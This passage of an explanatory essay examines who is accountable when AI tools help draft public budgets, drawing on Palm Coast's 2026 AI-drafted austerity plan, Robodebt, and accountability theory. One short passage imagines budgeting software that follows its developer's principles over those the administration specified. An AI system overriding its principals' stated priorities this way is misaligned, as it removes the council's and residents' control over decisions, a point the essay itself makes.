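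These arguments apply to different parts of her question. The chatbot can give a single answer about what it costs to repair the footbridge or which school roof will fail first, because that answer can later be checked against what happens. It would do better to ask what she wants to achieve before dividing money between roads, libraries and youth services, and to base its recommended split on her answer. If she cares most about library opening hours, it could suggest €400,000 for roads and €250,000 for each of the other two, and add that a council more worried about potholes would move €100,000 from libraries to roads.

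She would then get a definite proposal that is openly based on her own priorities. She may find the question tiresome if she hoped the chatbot would set those priorities for her, and a supplier that wants satisfied customers has a reason to leave the question out.

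## Who answers for a budget that an algorithm helped to shape

Safeguards won't catch every mistake, so some towns will adopt flawed budgets. If a library closes on Saturdays because a program counted loans and ignored visits, its users will want to know who decided that, and why. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

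Accountability requires all three parts. A mayor who publishes a long explanation of her budget but takes no questions has not accounted for it. Voters who remove her without hearing her reasons have punished her without holding her to account.

### From the finance office to the auditors

Officials answer first to the mayor or minister who will propose the budget, and an official who took a figure from software may be unable to explain it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a public servant in this position, who uses rating software to rank job applicants. She was poorly trained, so she doesn't know that the software is unreliable for the post she is filling. If a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she gives them truthfully, but they don't justify the decision.

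The mayor then answers to the council. If a councillor asks why the libraries lost money and the mayor replies that the program recommended it, she has explained where the figure came from but not defended it. He can insist that she defend the program's weights as her own choice. He usually can't question the supplier, whose contract is with the town's administration.

Voters judge politicians every few years on their whole record, so they depend on the press and the opposition to find out who did what. An algorithm's suggestions make that harder to find out, because the minutes record how the council voted but not which of the program's figures it accepted without checking.

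Auditors examine everyone else's actions, but only after the year has ended. By then the supplier may have updated the program, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, so auditors cannot reconstruct the original suggestion unless someone saved it. They often can't punish anyone themselves, but Loi and Spielkamp point out that the body with a right to the information need not be the one that imposes the sanction. For example, an auditor can report that the finance office used ten-year-old visitor numbers and leave the council to act on it.

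### Many people, none of them clearly responsible

Suppose the town's footbridge fails after the budget left out its repair. The supplier had built the program without a category for bridges, the works department kept its records in a format the program could not read, the finance officer ran the program as instructed, and the councillors passed the budget. Each of them can point to someone else who might have prevented the failure. Loi and Spielkamp call this distributed responsibility, and an older name for it is "the problem of many hands".

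They add two ways in which people come to rely on a system they do not control. One is induced acceptance, where somebody else has imposed the system or its goals and it is too hard to avoid. A council has little choice if the national finance ministry requires the program, or if the deadline leaves no time to prepare a budget without it. The other is acceptance through ignorance, where users would not rely on the system if they understood what it was doing. A forum should trace the reliance back to its source. If the ministry imposed the program, the forum should question the ministry as well as the councillors, and if nobody trained the finance officer, her manager should explain why.

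The company that develops the software is the hardest party to hold to account. Loi and Spielkamp argue that if citizens can question the administration but not the developer, their right to answers is only formal. They imagine a company whose head has better ethical judgement than anyone in government. Her software follows her principles instead of the ones the administration specified, and the community is better off. They still call this technocracy, though a benign form of it, because the people no longer govern themselves.

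A budgeting supplier might quietly give libraries more than the council's weights imply. Someone who cares only about results might welcome that, but they would have to trust the supplier to stay benevolent, because residents cannot vote it out.

### Blame that falls on the wrong person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, while the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and paid less attention to how automation had left them poorly prepared to take over.

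In a town hall, the finance officer is the person most likely to end up in this position. Her name is on the report, but she can't change the program's weights or see how it works. The idea applies less to most politicians, because a council that can refuse to buy the program has more control than the officer who runs it. It does apply to a new councillor who inherits the program weeks before her first budget vote.

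A politician can also escape blame that she deserves. A mayor who wants to cut library funding can choose the algorithm's weights to favor that cut and call the result independent analysis. Politicians have long used consultants this way. Albright found that a recommendation can reduce the repercussions of a decision for the person who makes it, which suggests why politicians would use an algorithm too.

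A chatbot makes this kind of cover cheap, because the mayor can ask again until she gets the answer she wants. Suppose each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of recommending the cut, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts will recommend it is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If she publishes only the favourable answer, residents will see a recommendation that looks impartial and will know nothing of the others.

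### The view that the vote keeps responsibility whole

Defenders of hybrid budgeting can reply that the councillors who voted for a budget are still responsible for it, whoever drafted it. Civil servants have always written budgets for ministers, and no minister can excuse a bad one by saying that an official drafted it. Widigan (2026) makes the same point in *AI can accelerate municipal finance. It cannot own the numbers*, an opinion piece for the Bond Buyer, which says that AI can work overnight but "cannot sit at the council table".

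This is the right rule for deciding who must answer. If politicians could pass part of their responsibility to a program, they would have a reason to use one whenever a decision was unpopular. The rule doesn't have to excuse anyone else, because one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. A supplier can be fully responsible for hiding a fault even when the council is fully responsible for voting without asking about faults. Loi and Spielkamp likewise hold that delegating a task to a machine remains the human's own act.

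Under this rule, however, a councillor can accept all the blame for the libraries' €150,000 and still be unable to explain it to the forum. Residents could then punish someone without learning what went wrong, and the next council might repeat the mistake.

### Palm Coast's AI-drafted austerity plan

Palm Coast, Florida, had to prepare in 2026 for a large loss of income. In June, the state legislature put a constitutional amendment on the November ballot that would raise the homestead exemption, the part of a main home's value exempt from most local property taxes, to $250,000 by 2028. According to the Palm Coast Observer's *Palm Coast Mayor Norris calls for austerity budget as revenue growth slows* (2026), property taxes supplied about 63 per cent of the city's general fund, which pays for policing, fire services, parks and administration.

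On 8 June the mayor, Mike Norris, emailed the city manager and the city attorney an "austerity" resolution that AI had largely drafted. He called it a "shell" and warned that the AI had not accounted for the city's existing stormwater fee, that merging the parks and public works departments might not be an option, and that a few other items might not apply.

The next day Norris described the resolution to the council aloud and proposed it without handing out the text. FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Mayor Norris Calls for 'Austerity Budget'* reports that one member doubted the city needed it. The city attorney explained that the council could approve a budget but could only make recommendations about staff, whom the city manager controls. Although the members had not read the resolution, they agreed that Norris should work on it.

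They asked for the email after the meeting, and FlaglerLive, a local news site, published it on 10 June. The draft proposed merging finance and procurement, although the two already formed a single department of 15 people. It also proposed funding rubbish collection entirely through fees, although fees already paid for it.

Norris pasted even the chatbot's speaking tips into his email, which Gollon (2026) prints in full in *Mike Norris Creates AI Draft for Palm Coast Budget Cuts*. The email ends with a section headed "How to use it at the podium", slogans such as "We cut admin before we cut cops", and an offer to look up the city's last budget and add estimated savings from "real figures". This suggests that the chatbot had not consulted the budget when it wrote the plan for cutting it. Some of its facts were correct, including its statement that property taxes made up 60 to 70 per cent of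 the general fund, and a reader who checked that figure first might have trusted the rest.

Vice Mayor Theresa Pontieri attacked the plan at a council meeting on 16 June. She could deliver only part of her prepared remarks, but FlaglerLive printed them in full. She listed measures the city had already taken, such as auctioning surplus vehicles and setting aside $1 million a year to preserve roads. It had also raised its fees on new development, and home builders were suing over them. Her most serious factual objection was that property taxes do not pay for water, sewers, road paving or waste collection. Cutting the general fund would therefore do nothing for three of the five "core services" that the draft was supposed to protect.

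Pontieri also objected to the draft's priorities. She wanted to keep the festivals and arts grants, and thought that turning off streetlights would make neighbourhoods less safe. These points, unlike the mistake about procurement, could not be settled by checking the city's records.

Norris replied that he had only given staff something to pare down, and he called the publication of his email fear-mongering. His defence has some merit, because he had told two officials that the text came from an AI and was partly wrong, and they might have removed the other errors before any vote. But he had already asked the council to have the resolution drawn up, so its members had good reason to examine what he had sent.

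His account also left it unclear how much of the plan was his. At the meeting he said "I do have the plan", while attributing its mistakes to AI's lack of information about Palm Coast. FlaglerLive could not establish which proposals came from him and which from the chatbot. The published email doesn't include his prompts to the chatbot, so residents could not tell whether he wanted to suspend arts grants or had just left the chatbot's idea in.

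The scrutiny worked partly because Norris had opponents. The local radio station 103.3 WVYB reported that the council had censured him twice, and that Pontieri and three colleagues had signed a letter asking Florida's governor to remove him. Members on good terms with the mayor might have read his draft less closely. Florida's open-government laws also give the public wide access to officials' emails, and in many other places this email would have stayed private.

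### What happened to the plan

Local reports of the later budget debates record no vote on the resolution. In July the council and the city manager argued about who should propose the cuts. According to FlaglerLive's *Palm Coast Council Considers Deep Cuts*, the manager wanted the council to decide which services to reduce, while Pontieri wanted the staff to bring proposals first. No algorithm was involved, but the argument shows why one might appeal to both sides, since neither would have had to propose cuts first.

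93.1 Coast Country's *Palm Coast City Council Adopts Budget, Millage Rate* reports that the council unanimously adopted a budget of about $534 million on 23 September. The city had cut jobs and funded fewer new deputies than the sheriff requested. The tax rate was the "rolled-back" rate Norris had called for in June, which keeps revenue from existing properties about level.

This outcome's resemblance to parts of the AI draft does not show that the draft influenced it. Pontieri had raised the possibility of a hiring freeze at the 9 June workshop, the day before the draft became public, and she wanted a lower tax rate than the council adopted. Property values were falling and the amendment was coming, so the city would probably have made cuts anyway.

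In Bovens's terms, Norris had to explain himself and his colleagues questioned him, but the consequences were mostly embarrassment. Only four people attended the September hearing, and one spoke. Voters approved the amendment on 3 November, according to CBS News' *Florida Amendment 3 is approved, deciding major property tax changes for homeowners*. They elected Pontieri to the county commission the same day, but 93.1 Coast Country's *Results of the 2026 General Elections* (2026) lists no race for mayor.

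The episode may also encourage politicians to hide their use of AI. Pontieri called the plan "a lazy attempt to substitute the use of AI" for hard work, and its origin became part of the case against it. A mayor who wants to avoid such criticism next time can correct the errors, but she can also delete the speaking tips and not mention the chatbot. Voluntary disclosure therefore tends to put those who disclose at a disadvantage. A rule requiring disclosure from every member and official would at least remove that disadvantage.

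### Robodebt and the ministers who approved it

In Palm Coast, eight days passed between the mayor's email and Pontieri's detailed rebuttal, and by then nothing in the draft had taken effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent out debt notices unchecked, and correcting it took years. According to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme's calculations were declared unlawful in 2019, three years after it began, and a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, started work only in 2022. By then an election had brought in a new government.

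The Royal Commission's 2023 report traced the failure to decisions people made before any notice went out. In 2014, officials in the social services department had advised that averaging people's income in this way would require a change in the law. The 2015 proposal to cabinet did not mention this. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also found that the head of the department that ran the scheme knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

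Robodebt's individual decisions were fully automated, but elected politicians had approved the scheme as a whole. Their approval made them responsible, as the defenders of the vote would insist, but it did not show the public what each of them had known. An inquiry had to establish that years later from documents and testimony. The government of the day accepted 56 of the inquiry's 57 recommendations, at least in principle.

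A hybrid budget could go wrong in the same way without any automated notices. If an official knows that the program's figures are unsound and the mayor does not ask about them, the council will vote in good faith on a misleading proposal. A record of the official's warning would show who knew, and the prospect of one might make the mayor more likely to ask.

### What the record must contain

Accountability depends on a record written when the decision is made, because people later remember their reasons as better than they were. When an algorithm suggests a budget, the record should let a councillor, journalist or auditor answer the questions in this table.

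| What the town keeps | What someone can find out |
|---|---|
| Every request to the program, with any standing instructions | Whether the mayor or the supplier set the priorities, and how often she asked |
| The program's version, weights and data, with known gaps | Whether the visitor numbers were current and the footbridge was included |
| The full output before anyone edited it | Which figures came from the program |
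| Each later change, with a name and a reason | What the politicians themselves decided |
| Warnings from staff, and the replies | Who knew about a problem before the vote |
| The names of those who ran, checked and approved it | Whom to question |

Palm Coast's published email met part of this standard. It contained the chatbot's output and the mayor's warnings, but not his request. The first row would also show whether a mayor had asked the chatbot ten times and published only one of its answers.

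Norris's complaint about publication still raises a difficulty, because politicians need some room to try out ideas that may prove foolish. If every question to a chatbot became public, they might use their own phones instead. Loi and Spielkamp distinguish between accountability directly to the public and accountability through auditors, which suggests a compromise. The town could publish the records behind anything a politician formally proposes and keep the rest for auditors. Auditors are also more likely to read the records, since the public tends to examine only the few cases that attract press attention.

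The 16 guidelines on AI in public administration that Loi and Spielkamp compared already recommend much of this. Between them, they recommend that governments disclose that a system exists, what it is for, what data it uses and how well it works. The British guidance calls for "a continuous chain of responsibility" covering everyone who designs or runs a system. The guidelines are less clear about what auditors are entitled to see and what they should look for.

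Audit bodies have begun to fill that gap. In a 2021 framework, the United States Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, asks agencies for evidence about governance, data, performance and monitoring. The OECD wants governments to be able to trace a system's training data and, where possible, to open its source code. It wants audit offices and independent fiscal institutions to train their staff in data science and to check whether the data behind a system are complete. It also asks finance ministries to reconsider who is accountable for what whenever a system takes over judgements that people used to make.

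For a budget, the source code matters less than the weights and the data, which a councillor can understand and dispute. A town is most likely to secure access to them before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The contract can also require the supplier to keep old versions of the program and to answer questions from the council and its auditors. Without such a clause, the supplier can cite trade secrecy and refuse to explain why the footbridge is missing, leaving the finance officer to explain it alone.
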